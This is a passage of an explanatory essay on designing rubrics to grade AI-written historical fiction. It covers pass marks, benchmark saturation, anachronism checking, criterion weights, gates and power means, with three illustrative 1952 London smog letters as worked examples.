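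In the borderline-group method, a panel picks out real pieces that are neither clear passes nor clear fails, and the median score of that group becomes the pass mark. The method would also work for a single criterion. Editors could collect 20 endings they are undecided about, a grader could score them from 1 to 5 under L1, and the median would become the pass mark for L1. This method probably suits fiction better, since editors judge real stories for a living and almost never estimate probabilities.

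It is unclear whether anyone has applied either method to fiction. Chakrabarty and colleagues set no pass mark for the total, and Hou and colleagues reported the share of stories that passed each test.

Li, Zhu and colleagues chose their cutoff by trying out different values. Their judge rated each machine-written story against the professional story on the same plot, from "significantly worse" (−2) to "significantly better" (+2). It rated each pair twice, swapping the order of the stories to cancel out any preference for whichever came first. The cutoff that best reproduced the experts' rankings was a combined score of −2, so a story passed a test if it was on average no more than slightly worse than the professional one. With Claude 3.5 as the judge, the full method put 75% of pairs of stories in the same order as the experts, compared with 64% for the original yes-or-no questions.

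They argue that this is a reasonable standard because the professional stories score well above the minimum. That may be right, but the search didn't test it. The search found the cutoff that worked best for ranking stories, and an editor might start accepting them at a different point. The pass mark also depends on which stories are being graded. If every story is far worse than its professional counterpart, they all fail, and the test can't rank them.

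### When nearly every story passes

A pass mark that works well one year may be useless a few years later if nearly every story then passes. A criterion separates two stories only when one passes and the other fails. If a proportion *p* of stories pass, the chance that two stories picked at random get different verdicts is 2*p*(1 − *p*). That chance is 50% when half the stories pass, 18% when nine in ten pass, and zero when they all pass, because the criterion then adds the same point to every total.

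When the same problem affects a whole benchmark, researchers call it saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and are near the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are close together but well below that level, the benchmark has only stagnated.

The results from *CreativityPrism* include something like each case. On endings, the top five models each passed between nine and 12 of the 12 stories, which is near the maximum and too close to rank them with confidence. On perspectives, the top five each passed between two and four, which is just as hard to rank but leaves plenty of room for higher scores. The endings test needs a higher standard, and the perspectives test needs more stories or perhaps a better question.

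*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies a numerical version of this idea to seven writing benchmarks, including WritingBench. Its index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the top models' scores divided by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. A gap twice its uncertainty gives 0.02, which counts as low saturation, and a gap half its uncertainty gives 0.78, which counts as high. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation.

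Pass marks can also become outdated as models' faults change. The raters in 2023 noticed that the models kept writing about "tendrils" and "inky" darkness. A cliché test based on those words would fail few stories by a model that had replaced them with new clichés, and the rising pass rate would look like progress.

An old criterion may still be worth keeping as a basic check, as F2 is. For ranking, the builder can ask graders to compare stories that have all passed. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which didn't involve fiction, suggests that side-by-side judging can still help tell models apart when all their answers are correct. Its advantage shrank, though, on questions that more of the models could solve.

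The other option is to raise the standard. L1 could require an ending that the story prepares for and that a reader would not have predicted halfway through. This would also restore some of the surprise that the first rewriting lost. But a pass would then mean something different, so the builder would have to regrade the earlier stories before claiming that newer ones are better or worse.

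## Checking historical accuracy in a story

The smog checklist has two criteria for historical errors. H1 covers events, and H2 covers objects, institutions and expressions. Neither covers attitudes, so a letter can pass both even if its writer has modern attitudes.

### Four kinds of fault

An event that contradicts the historical record is usually the easiest fault to prove. For example, a grader can look up the date of the coronation in Story C in any reference book. A yes-or-no criterion works well here, provided the grader notices that there is a date to check.

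For an object or an institution, the relevant date is when people could first buy it or join it, which may be long after its invention. Bell Labs made the first transistor in 1947, five years before the smog, so a grader who looked up "transistor" instead of "transistor radio" would pass Story B. But H2 depends on whether this bus conductor could have had this radio in his kitchen, and he could not, because the first transistor radio went on sale two years after the smog, in America. A yes-or-no criterion can also handle this if it is worded to cover availability.

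Expressions are harder to check, because a historical dictionary gives the earliest printed use its editors have found, and people may have been saying the word for years by then. A phrase can also sound wrong even when every word in it is old enough. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models represent the years 1831 to 1930, gives an example from medicine. An 1888 textbook calls the heartbeat "the real cause" of blood flow, whereas a modern model wrote of its "primary driver", a phrase that was rare before 1960. The meaning also shifts slightly, because "the real cause" implies that there is only one. H2 can catch a word coined in 1970, but it is little help with a phrase that was merely unusual in 1952, because somebody would have to count its uses in dated texts and then decide how rare is too rare.

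H2 also misses the opposite fault, which is making the writing too old-fashioned. Underwood and colleagues found that models writing nineteenth-century dialogue put in "thees" and "thous" where they don't belong and made female characters exaggeratedly pious. Such a passage would pass because it contains nothing from after its period.

Attitudes are the hardest of the four to check. Suppose the typist in Story A asks a stranger to put out his cigarette because his smoke might damage her health. Most British men smoked in 1952, and the request would have seemed very odd, but no reference book can show that nobody ever made it. The best evidence is letters and diaries written by similar people at the time. But people of the same period disagreed. One *Chronologic* question is about how much Western education in India owed to the British official Thomas Macaulay. A colonial commission gave him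 the credit in 1882, while an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922 gave it to Indians themselves. So a grader should ask what a London bus conductor might have thought in 1952, rather than what people in general thought.

Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, notes that nobody now alive can describe from experience what social life was like before about 1930, and concludes that expert opinion needs checking against surviving documents. The smog of December 1952 is an easier case. Somebody who was ten then is now 84 and could check all three letters against their own memories, although they may not remember accurately how people talked 74 years ago.

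Hindsight is one part of this problem that a yes-or-no question can check. A letter dated 9 December 1952, for example, can't give the London smog's death toll as 4,000, because nobody had counted the dead by then.

### What a story may invent

No archive mentions the conductor in Story B or the brother he fell out with, which is acceptable in historical fiction. The genre consists largely of things that the record neither supports nor excludes. H1 allows them because an event fails only if it contradicts the record. A stricter criterion such as "every event is documented" would fail almost every historical novel.

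*Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado, 2026) reports on simulated conversations between a warrior and a blacksmith in Iron Age Spain. The models invented a healer mother, yew-wood sword hilts and a story about a tribe called the Atuatuci. The researchers accepted inventions that were coherent and free of anachronism, but stressed that this didn't make them historically verified. Caesar wrote about the Atuatuci, so they suit the century, but they lived in what is now Belgium, far from Spain, and a check on dates alone would miss the mismatch in place.

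Invented details about public figures are riskier than those about private people, because there is more evidence that could contradict them. A writer can send the conductor anywhere in London on the Saturday of the smog, but if the story puts Winston Churchill on the conductor's bus, a reader may be able to find out where Churchill was that day.

### A checking procedure

A grader who reads straight through and then answers H1 and H2 from memory will miss things. It is safer to work from a list:

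1. Note the letter's date, its place and its writer, since these determine what it can mention and what the writer can know.
2. Copy out every phrase that depends on a date, including those that look harmless. Besides events and objects, this means prices, job titles, turns of phrase and anything the writer takes for granted.
3. Look up each phrase and write down the source. The source may support it, contradict it or be silent. Only a contradiction is a fault.
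4. Grade each fault by how much of the story depends on it. It is slight if changing a few words would repair it, moderate if a passage needs rewriting, and serious if the plot or the ending would collapse.
5. Record any departure that seems deliberate, with the evidence for thinking so.

Here are four phrases from the smog stories, checked in this way.

| Phrase | What the grader finds | Verdict |
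|---|---|---|
| A: the film she could not see | Screenings ended early because of the smog | Supported |
| B: the quarrel with his brother | Nothing, as one would expect | Invention, no fault |
| B: the transistor radio | First commercial model, 1954 | Contradicted; slight |
| C: the crowds at the coronation | Coronation on 2 June 1953 | Contradicted; slight or moderate |

The radio is a minor error because the conductor can write "the wireless", which he would probably have called it anyway. The seriousness of the coronation error depends on the memory's purpose in the letter. If the widow only needs a crowd to contrast with the empty streets, she can remember the old King's funeral, which filled the streets of London that February. If the crowd has to be happy, she will need an earlier occasion, such as the end of the war in Europe, and the passage about the young Queen will have to be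 cut.

The fifth step matters for Story C as well. In her letter, the widow remembers a coronation that hadn't happened yet. The grader should treat this as the author's mistake rather than a sign that her mind is failing, because her voice is steady throughout and nothing else in the story suggests confusion. Novelists often acknowledge their historical changes in an afterword, but F3 bans notes outside the story, so any permission to depart from the record has to come from the brief or the story itself.

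*Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) used another method to check 30,000 generated pictures of people in past centuries. A language model first listed the anachronisms that each prompt might produce and wrote a yes-or-no question about each one. Three models then answered the questions for each picture, with the majority deciding. The method found headphones in scenes set in the eighteenth century and a laptop in one set in the 1930s.

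A list written in advance suits common mistakes and can be reused for thousands of stories, but it covers only the mistakes its writer thought of. A list for a story set in December 1952 might well include mobile phones and leave out the coronation. Copying phrases from the story to check avoids this problem, although the person copying may still pass over a phrase that seems natural. With only three stories to grade, it is worth doing both.

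### Can models write in period?

The need for this checking depends partly on how often models get the past wrong. In an earlier study, *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, three of the *Chronologic* researchers tried the simplest remedies. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. A second model, trained to estimate when a text was written, then dated the continuations. Its estimates clustered in the twenty-first century, and showing GPT-4o 20 examples instead of one didn't help.

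Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, worked much better. After training on about 2,000 examples from the period, the smaller GPT-4o-mini wrote continuations whose estimated dates closely matched those of real books. But a model that only estimates dates can't detect an idea from 2010 in a passage that sounds like 1910.

The researchers chose subjects that people understood differently before the First World War. Alsace was then part of Germany, for example, and doctors often blamed beriberi on a fungus instead of a poor diet. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini again, on questions and answers about such subjects, and asked three human experts whether each model's answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. The experts accepted 48% of answers from the ordinary GPT-4o-mini, 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from the fine-tuned model.

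Those percentages are difficult to interpret because nobody asked the experts to rate genuine passages in the same way. The experts also found the work hard and often had to look things up. They agreed 79.4% of the time, but kappa was only 0.554 because they called answers plausible about twice as often as not. They struggled, for example, to decide how ethnocentric an answer had to be to suit 1914. This is the best evidence that a yes-or-no criterion for attitudes would be unreliable, since even experts judging short answers found it hard.

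In a second test, which was easier to interpret, new experts saw four unlabeled answers to the same question and had to pick the one from a real period source. They chose the genuine passage 56% of the time, but fairly often (30%) mistook the fine-tuned model's answer for it. They chose GPT-4o's answer 10% of the time and GPT-4o-mini's 4%.

The result on prompting no longer holds for newer models. *Chronologic* has 866 questions drawn from 187 texts, and each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. On a scale from 0 to 100 for matching the style of the right date, GPT-4o scored 19.6 and GPT-6-Astra scored 99.3, with no fine-tuning. When asked for something from 1884, GPT-6-Astra usually produces prose that the dating model places within four years of that date.

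The models' style is still more convincing than their content. For the hardest questions, a model had to write a passage or a line of dialogue that might have appeared in the given source. A model judge compared each answer with the genuine one and with several wrong ones, using a list of reasons for rejecting an answer. The best score was 71.7 and GPT-4o scored 26.0, on a scale where genuine answers average 90. In one failed answer, GPT-4o wrote as an army engineer in 1861 comparing two kinds of coastal gun. The paragraph said that both would remain in use until the newer technology matured, and Underwood and colleagues suspect that it lost marks because this showed too much knowledge of the future.

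A smog letter by a current model is therefore unlikely to sound as if it were written in 2026. Its faults are more likely to be hindsight and caricature, and the ten criteria would catch few such faults.

### Can models spot the errors?

Most tests of the ability to check historical accuracy use single sentences. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes a typical one, which asks whether a sentence about a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima contains an anachronism.

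Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested less obvious statements. They gave GPT-4.1 batches of statements about American presidents, such as that one of them had traveled by railroad while in office, and asked whether each was possible. The model was right between 91% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the batch.

It wrongly accepted that George W. Bush and Barack Obama might have used generative AI as president. It also rejected things that were possible, including a railroad journey by William Henry Harrison in 1841 and photographs of Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore in office. Rejecting the photographs was particularly odd because the prompt included a photograph of James K. Polk, an earlier president, as an example of something possible.

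The study's answer key seems to be wrong in at least one case. It counts GPT-4.1 as wrong for denying that Ulysses S. Grant used the White House telephone, but by the study's own dates, Grant left office in 1877 and the White House had no telephone until 1879. Anyone who builds a historical test has to check facts as carefully as the model is expected to.

GPT-4.1 did worse when several dates mattered at once. When asked whether four presidents had all been alive at the same time, it correctly said yes for only 62 to 66% of the groups that had. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and it was the only one given the anachronism test. On a different task in the same study, GPT-5 made no errors putting presidents in order when it had time to reason. In *Chronologic*, recent models scored above 90 on questions of knowledge and inference, including some trick questions. In one of these, a radio hobbyist of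 1924 is asked about the advantages of an antenna that didn't exist until the 1940s, and the correct response is that there is not enough information.

These results only partly apply to fiction. They show that a good model can usually judge a historical claim once someone has pointed it out, which is the third step of the checking procedure, but not that it would find the claim in a story, which is the second. A sentence about Lincoln's microphone names both together, whereas in Story C the date is at the top of the letter, the coronation is halfway down, and nothing nearby mentions 1953.

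The tests also leave out many awkward cases. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman removed any president whose term overlapped the gap between an invention and its first recorded use in the White House, so that every remaining answer would be clear. The transistor radio in Story B falls into a similar gap, between the transistor (1947) and the transistor radio (1954). They also dropped questions about whether two people could have exchanged letters, because the model failed to separate what was possible from what was likely, even though fiction is full of possible but unlikely events.

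Then there is the number of claims. A story of 700 words might easily contain 20 that depend on a date. If a model wrongly rejects 5% of true or possible claims, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it rejects at least one in a flawless story is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Since a single reported anachronism fails a story on H2, nearly two thirds of flawless stories would fail. Even at an error rate of 1%, 18% would fail. A model that reports an anachronism should therefore have to cite a source, and the grader should read it before deducting the point.

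Longer pieces of writing reveal weaknesses that short questions don't. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on the Polish school-leaving exam in history, which includes essays. The models came close to full marks, but some of their answers put things in the wrong period.

*Chronologic* reports more encouraging results for comparison. Models that could reason first picked a genuine passage over one of their own low-scoring answers 71 to 84% of the time. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 5 was given four sentences about sleeves and asked to find the two that didn't come from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s, and it found both. One was by a language model, and its long description of a sleeve gave it away by not naming a fabric. The other was genuine but British and about 40 years too early. These tests again used single sentences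 and short passages, and none of these studies asked a model to find an anachronism hidden in a complete story.

### How much an error matters

Aristotle thought that errors of fact mattered less than bad art. In chapter 25 of the *Poetics* he separates faults in the art itself from incidental ones, such as a mistake about medicine or a painting of a horse with both right legs forward at once. Pacing horses do move like this, so he too may have flagged something possible. He argues that a painter who doesn't know that a female deer has no horns has made a smaller mistake than one who paints the deer badly. By this standard, Story C, which is well written but inaccurate, has a smaller fault than Story A, which is accurate but poorly written.

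But Aristotle doesn't excuse every error. He accepts an impossibility if it makes the work more striking, as when Achilles chases Hector in the *Iliad* while the whole Greek army stands and watches. He doesn't accept one if the poet could have achieved the same effect without it, because poets should avoid every kind of error where possible. The coronation fails this test because the widow could remember a different crowd, so it is still a fault, though a small one.

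People learn history from stories, which is one argument for checking accuracy strictly. *More than true or false*, a study of how readers judge claims about science, discusses how inaccurate texts can leave people with false beliefs. It cites an experiment in which people answered general-knowledge questions and, two weeks later, read stories containing plausible errors about the same facts before answering again. According to *Memory of Fictional Information*, confusing fiction with fact could matter because people base beliefs and plans on what they remember as fact, and fiction is a poorer guide to the real world.

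This argument applies most strongly to errors that readers can't see. *What if Hitler had won WWII and met Kennedy in 1964?* used eye tracking to follow people as they read a story set in an altered past. At the first sign that Hitler was alive in 1964, they compared the story with what they knew, then accepted its world while reading. They also rated it less historically real than ordinary historical fiction. Story C gives no such warning, so readers who don't already know when the coronation took place may come away with the wrong year.

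The fourth step of the procedure should therefore record how much of the story depends on each fault and what a trusting reader would wrongly believe because of it. The two can differ greatly. If Story B mentioned in passing that a factory fire had caused the smog, an editor could delete the remark in seconds, but it would mislead readers about the main event far more than the radio does.

How strictly to grade accuracy also depends on the brief. A request for a story set in London in December 1952 implies that the details should fit, even though it never mentions accuracy. A museum that wanted the letter for an exhibition would have good reason to insist on every date, while a magazine might print Story C after changing one sentence. Whether either should make H1 a gate depends on what else they want from the story, but both should tell the writer beforehand how strict they will be.

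## Essential and optional criteria: weights, gates and totals

A rubric builder can make a lifeless ending count against a story more than thirty surplus words do, either by giving the ending more points or by failing any story without a good ending. The choice affects which of the three smog stories ranks first.

Either way, the builder has to sort the criteria first. Here is one way to do it for the smog checklist:

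| Level | Criteria | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | F2 (letter form), H1 (events), L1 (ending), L4 (consistency) | 5 |
| Important | H2 (objects and expressions), L2 (voice), L3 (cliché) | 3 |
| Optional | F1 (length), F3 (no notes), H3 (period details) | 1 |

Parts of this are debatable. H1 is essential because the brief names a real week in history, even though an editor could fix the coronation in a sentence or two. A magazine with no room for 830 words would make F1 essential too.

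### Weighted sums

In a weighted sum, each criterion adds its weight when the story passes it:

score = weights of the criteria passed ÷ total of all the weights

The ten weights add up to 32. Story A loses 11 points for failing L1, L2 and L3, so it gets 21/32, or 0.66. Story B loses 5 points for its length, its note and its radio, and Story C loses 5 for the coronation, so both get 27/32, or 0.84. With equal weights, Stories A, B and C scored 0.70, 0.70 and 0.90.

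The weights have therefore broken the tie between A and B but created one between B and C. B beats A whenever an essential and an important criterion together outweigh two optional ones, as they would under any sensible weights. B and C tie only because one essential criterion (5) happens to equal one important and two optional ones (3 + 1 + 1). If the essential weight were 6, B would win, and if it were 4, C would win.

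Published weights are just as arbitrary. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts and assign each criterion to one of four categories. The researchers then set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for "pitfall". A pitfall criterion names a common or dangerous mistake and is worded so that avoiding it earns the points, as in "the response avoids misinformation". H2 and L3 are pitfalls, since each names something the story must avoid. With these weights, A gets 0.65, B 0.80 and C 0.86, so C ranks first again.

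Gunjal and colleagues say fixed weights "can be brittle". They got their best results by giving a model judge the labeled criteria and having it assign one overall mark.

The weights can also be steeper. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades financial spreadsheets on up to 129 criteria, has four levels of importance. Its weights rise so sharply that, within a category, failing one top-level criterion lowers the score more than failing five that are merely important. The builder of the smog checklist could go further and raise the essential weight to 13. The other six criteria have a combined weight of 12, so a story that failed one essential criterion would always score below one that met all four. B would then get 0.92, C 0.80 and A 0.70.

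### Gates

A gate goes further and makes the whole score zero:

score = 0 if any essential criterion fails; otherwise, the weighted sum

Story A fails L1 and Story C fails H1, so both get 0. Story B meets all four essential criteria and keeps its 0.84.

KWBench, Maloo's benchmark of professional tasks, has a version of this with three tiers of five criteria each:

score = 0 if any mandatory criterion fails; otherwise, 0.40 + 0.35*g* + 0.25*i*

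Here *g* is the share of "good-to-have" criteria that the answer passes, and *i* is the share of "ideal" ones. If the three levels of the smog checklist stand in for the three tiers, Story B passes two of its three good-to-have criteria (L2 and L3) and one of its three ideal ones (H3):

0.40 + 0.35 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.72

Under this rule no answer can score between 0 and 0.40, so a model's rank depends mostly on how often it passes the gate. On the tasks where each model passed, GPT-5.4 averaged 84.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 82.6%. But Opus passed on 61 tasks and GPT-5.4 on only 47, so Maloo ranks Opus first, with an overall mean of 22.6% against 17.7%.

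Some gates are more lenient. The one in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* allows one essential criterion to be only partly met. Suppose a grader gives Story C half credit on H1 because the coronation is a single mistaken memory. C then passes the gate, scores 29.5/32, or 0.92, and beats Story B. But if the grader also thinks the widow's ending is only partly earned, C has two half-met essentials and its score drops to 0.

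*PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents working in PowerPoint, avoids the sudden drop:

score = average of the critical criteria − λ × (1 − average of the non-critical criteria)

λ (lambda) sets how much the non-critical criteria matter. These criteria can only take points away, so a story that fails one of four critical criteria can't score above 0.75. The score can't go below zero. With λ at 0.3, Story A gets 0.65, Story B 0.85 and Story C 0.75.

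Here are the results side by side:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Weights of 5, 3 and 1 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Weights from *Rubrics as Rewards* | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Weights of 13, 3 and 1 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Weights of 5, 3 and 1, with a gate | 0 | 0.84 | 0 |
| KWBench's rule | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| PPT-Eval's rule, λ = 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

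The ten verdicts are the same in every row. B comes first or joint first in five of the seven rows, and C in three. A, the dull story, never does, but the gates tie it with C, which seems wrong. A weight of 13 gives B the same clear win as a gate and still ranks C above A.

### The power mean

When graders give marks on a scale, there is another way to limit compensation. The power mean raises each mark to some power *p*, averages the results, and then reverses the operation:

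power mean = (average of *x*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

Suppose a story gets 9 for voice, 9 for setting and 1 for its ending. The ordinary average is 6.33. To find the power mean with *p* = 0.5, the grader takes the square roots (3, 3 and 1), averages them to get 2.33, and squares that to get 5.44. A story with more even marks of 7, 6 and 6 has the same ordinary average, but its power mean is 6.32, which is barely lower.

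Lower values of *p* are stricter. The uneven story's score falls to 4.33 as *p* approaches 0, and approaches 1, the story's lowest mark, when *p* is a very large negative number. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (Meshkov, 2026) lets graders adjust this strictness, so they can grade a medical system strictly and a chatbot leniently from the same set of verdicts. Its scores for whether a text stuck to its source correlated with human ratings at 0.667, compared with 0.676 for RAGAS, an existing tool that takes a plain average of yes-or-no verdicts. Adjusting the strictness therefore made grading more flexible but not more accurate.

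The power mean doesn't help with a checklist, where each criterion scores 0 or 1. Those numbers are their own square roots, so with *p* = 0.5 the formula squares the share of criteria passed. Stories A and B would each get 0.49 and C would get 0.81, which leaves their order unchanged.

Lech Mazur's *LLM Creative Story‑Writing Benchmark V4*, a prominent fiction benchmark, asks for stories of 600 to 800 words. Each story must include ten required elements, such as a character, an object and a setting. Seven model judges mark it from 0 to 10 on eight questions about craft, worth 60% of the weight, and ten about the elements, worth 40%. The benchmark then combines the marks using a weighted power mean with *p* = 0.5. Mazur calls this a "soft-minimum" because weak marks lower the score more than strong ones raise it.

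The effect is small when only one mark out of 18 is bad. If a story got 9 on everything except its setting, where it got 1, the ordinary weighted average would be 8.68 and the power mean 8.53. A story could ignore the London smog and lose about half a point. *A new class of composite indicators* (2022), a statistical paper about combining measures into one index, notes that a power mean still lets high scores make up for low ones, and proposes an extra penalty that grows with the unevenness of the scores. According to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, the benchmark has since dropped absolute scores and has model judges compare stories in pairs.

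### When a gate makes sense

The argument for gates is that some failures make the rest of the work worthless. One of Maloo's tasks is to write a performance improvement plan for a difficult senior engineer who has already sued a former employer. If one goal in the plan depends on feedback from colleagues, the engineer can argue in court that those colleagues conspired. Good writing elsewhere in the plan won't help the company, so a weighted average that gave credit for it would be misleading. Every leading model Maloo tested wrote a conventional plan and scored zero.

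A few faults in fiction are like this. If the brief asks for a letter and the writer sends a play, the quality of the dialogue doesn't matter. But a story with a weak ending isn't worthless in the way a legally compromised document is. Readers often forgive weak endings, and an editor who liked the first 600 words might ask for a new last paragraph.

The other trouble with gates is that they magnify mistakes in grading. Suppose that each of four gates wrongly fails a sound story 10% of the time, and that the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one is

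1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

So a third of sound stories would score zero. In a weighted sum, the same mistake would lower the score by 5 points out of 32. If the mistakes tended to fall on the same stories, perhaps because one grader was harsh about everything, the share of sound stories scoring zero could be as low as 10%, and it can't go above 40%. Better graders help, but even at an error rate of 5%, four independent gates would reject 19% of sound stories.

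A gate therefore needs a criterion that graders judge reliably. F2 qualifies, since hardly anyone will disagree about whether a story is a letter. H1 and L4 probably qualify too, if the grader must cite a source for the contradiction or quote the two passages that conflict.

L1 is much more doubtful. The experts' kappa on the Torrance test of endings was only 0.48, and used as a gate, the test would sometimes have rejected a published story. An editor at *The New Yorker* had presumably disagreed with those verdicts, though they weren't necessarily mistakes. The narrower version of L1 may be more reliable, but nobody has measured it.

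A panel of three graders would reduce wrongful failures. If each grader wrongly fails a sound ending 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Requiring all three to fail the ending before the gate applies cuts this to 0.1%. But the unanimous rule misses more real failures. If each grader catches a bad ending 80% of the time, all three will catch it only 51% of the time. That may be acceptable for L1, because a story shouldn't score zero for an ending that graders disagree about.

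Keeping the reliable gates and demoting L1 to an ordinary weight of 5 is an obvious compromise, but it gives bad results. Story A would no longer fail a gate and would get 0.66, while Story C would still get 0 because of the coronation. Criteria that graders judge reliably tend to concern facts and format, so if a rubric gates only those, a story can get 0 for a wrong date but not for being dull. For this brief, it seems better to make F2 the only gate and give every other criterion a weight. A museum might reasonably make H1 a gate too.

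### Does weighting improve the grading?

Several 2026 studies tested whether weights help a rubric give the higher score to the answer people preferred. None tested fiction specifically.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) derives weights from comparisons between criteria. A language model sees two criteria at a time and picks the one that is more important for the prompt, or neither. It answers twice, with the order swapped, and a preference counts only if both answers agree. A standard matrix calculation then turns the preferences into weights. It comes as close as possible to giving the preferred criterion in each pair a fixed multiple of the other's weight. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, the model reconsiders them. One round for the ten smog criteria would take 90 questions, but the weights would then apply to every story written to that brief.

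These weights beat equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. When the model was asked to assign all the weights at once, results ranged from 0.9 points worse than equal weights to 0.8 points better. The coarse labels from *Rubrics as Rewards* gained 0.1 to 2.6 points, a good part of the benefit for far less work. The full method may look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose two of its settings separately for each benchmark.

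The new weights also helped in training. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to score well on rubrics, then measured how often a judge preferred its answers to a reference model's, adjusting for length. The win rate was 42.1% before training, 43.7% after training with equal weights, and 46.4% after training with the new weights.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, weighted criteria by how certain the judge's verdicts were, regardless of the criteria's importance. They asked the judge about each criterion in six wordings with the same meaning. Six yes answers meant a stable verdict, and a three-to-three split was close to a guess. They compared this stability with about 2,000 verdicts whose correct answers were known, a technique called conformal calibration, and gave less weight to verdicts that looked unreliable. With three judges on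 five benchmarks, this beat equal weights every time, by 1.5 to 13.4 points. Some of the gain came from asking six times and taking the majority answer.

For fiction, it could be dangerous to give more weight to the criteria a judge can be sure about. A judge can be sure that Story B has 830 words but much less sure that its ending is earned. If the four literary criteria got half the weight of the other six for this reason, Story A would score 0.81 and Story B only 0.63, so the dull letter would win because its faults are hard to prove.

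Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, seem to contradict both studies. They kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, changed only how the verdicts were combined, and found no consistent gain. Their simplest method got 73.2% of pairs right with one judge and 73.0% with another. Adding a formula that adjusts for correlated criteria gave 72.2% and 73.3%. Grouping the criteria into a tree and combining the scores branch by branch slightly lowered accuracy with both judges. They conclude that effective rubrics depend more on how the criteria are designed than on how the scores are combined.

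But even their simplest method used weights, which a model had set by rating each criterion's importance from 1 to 5. The study therefore shows only that more elaborate methods add little to simple importance weights, and it can't show whether those weights beat equal ones. Yang and colleagues' figures fit this reading. In their tests, the same correlation formula beat equal weights on all six benchmarks but did about as well as the coarse labels.

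The studies also differ in who wrote the criteria. Qian and colleagues used criteria written by experts, so weights might matter less when the criteria are good, though the other two studies offer little support for this. Yang and colleagues' gains were about as large on benchmarks that came with their own rubrics as on those with generated ones. Pan and colleagues tried both human-written and generated criteria on the same prompts and usually gained more with the human-written ones.

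Their figures also show that weighting does little to close the gap between model-written and human-written criteria on RubricBench. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, weighting raised the accuracy of model-written criteria only from 50.1% to 51.5%, while human-written criteria reached 78.0% with equal weights. A builder's time is therefore better spent improving the criteria than adjusting their weights.

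The weights don't need to be tailored to each prompt either. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of training AI agents to behave safely, compared one fixed set of weights with weights that a judge generated for each task. The fixed set did as well or slightly better on safety with all three models, and usefulness hardly changed.

The case for simple weights predates language models. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes examined formulas that combine several numbers to predict another, such as a graduate student's grades. The standard approach is to calculate the best weights from past cases, but Dawes found that formulas with equal weights also beat experts' intuition, and he called equal weighting "quite robust". One of his examples gauges a couple's happiness by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Harford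 (2026) recounts in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued.

Equal weights work well largely because good qualities tend to go together. In Mazur's benchmark, the marks for craft and for the required elements correlated at 0.836. If both sets of marks vary equally, totals weighted 60/40 and 40/60 would correlate at 0.99, so it would hardly matter which was used. The weights matter when a text is good in one way and bad in another, so they make a big difference to the smog stories, which were designed to have opposite strengths and weaknesses. A builder ranking whole models over hundreds of stories can probably use equal weights and get much the same order, but the choice between A and B depends on the weights.

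Dawes's result also depends on someone first choosing the right variables, which may not have been done for a rubric. A list with six equally weighted criteria on format and one on the ending gives format most of the weight. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either, because a model judge separates good from bad more sharply on some criteria than on others.

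### Counting one fault twice

When several criteria overlap, the quality they reward gets extra, hidden weight. Yang and colleagues give an invented example in which two answers discuss whether to extend opening hours. One explains the benefits and drawbacks, while the other mostly makes a recommendation. The second answer is less informative but wins because three of the criteria reward a recommendation in slightly different words.

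A simple test for overlap is whether a text could pass one criterion and fail the other. A pompous uncle can have a distinct and steady voice made entirely of clichés, and a letter can avoid every cliché and still sound like nobody in particular. L2 and L3 are therefore different criteria, even if most stories that fail one also fail the other. Correlation alone is a poor reason to merge criteria, because good writers tend to be good at several things.

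A grader can still count the same evidence twice. If the only signs that the typist's voice is flat are the phrases "blanket of fog" and "deafening silence", Story A loses points for them under both L2 and L3. Letting each quoted passage count against only one criterion prevents this. With weights of 5, 3 and 1, Story A would then lose 8 points instead of 11 and rise from 0.66 to 0.75, still behind B and C.

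With equal weights, the same correction would make the ranking worse. Story A would go from seven passes to eight and overtake Story B, which stays at seven. The double counting had made up for the small penalty for dullness, so a builder who removes overlaps from an unweighted checklist should check the weights at the same time.

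## Literary quality, history and format on one checklist

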